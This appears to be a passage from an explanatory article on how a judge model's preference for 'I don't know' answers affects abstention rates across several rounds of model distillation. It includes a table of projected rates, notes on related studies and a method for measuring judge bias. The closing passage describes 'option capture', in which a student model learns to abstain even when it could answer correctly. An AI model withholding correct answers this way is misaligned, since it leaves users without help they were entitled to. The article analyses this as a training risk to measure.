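a(1 − a)(2w − 1).

It is zero when w is one half, negative when w is lower and positive when w is higher. The table starts with a model that abstains on 30% of these questions, under the assumption that each student copies its data exactly.

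| Judge prefers the abstention | After one student | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 22% | 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 26% | 19% | 13% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 34% | 43% | 53% |

Letting the judge call a tie would slow the decline in abstentions. Suppose a judge that prefers abstentions 30% of the time calls a tie on half of the mixed pairs, and the pipeline picks a reply at random for each tie. If the judge is just as biased on the other half, w rises from 30% to 40%, and the fifth student abstains on 13% of the questions instead of 4%.

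In real pipelines, developers add new data, change judges and filter answers in other ways, and a student doesn't reproduce its training data exactly. Rath, Zhang and colleagues, and Xi and colleagues each studied a single step from teacher to student, so their experiments can't show whether a loss of abstention grows, levels off or reverses over several steps.

Research on other features of text gives some reason to expect models to lose rare behavior. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that unusual content disappeared first. Abstentions are unusual in most training mixtures. But the experiment measured how well the models predicted ordinary text and didn't track "I don't know", and no judge chose between replies. A judge could speed up the loss or prevent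 it, depending on w.

A developer can measure w before training anything by giving the judge questions with known answers, pairing "I don't know" with a wrong answer in some cases and the right answer in others. The developer needs the judge's rate of picking "I don't know" in both cases, because a judge that picks it over 70% of wrong answers and also over 70% of right answers just prefers abstentions, whether or not the other answer is correct. Training on its verdicts would push the student towards option capture, which means choosing "I don't know" even when it could answer correctly.
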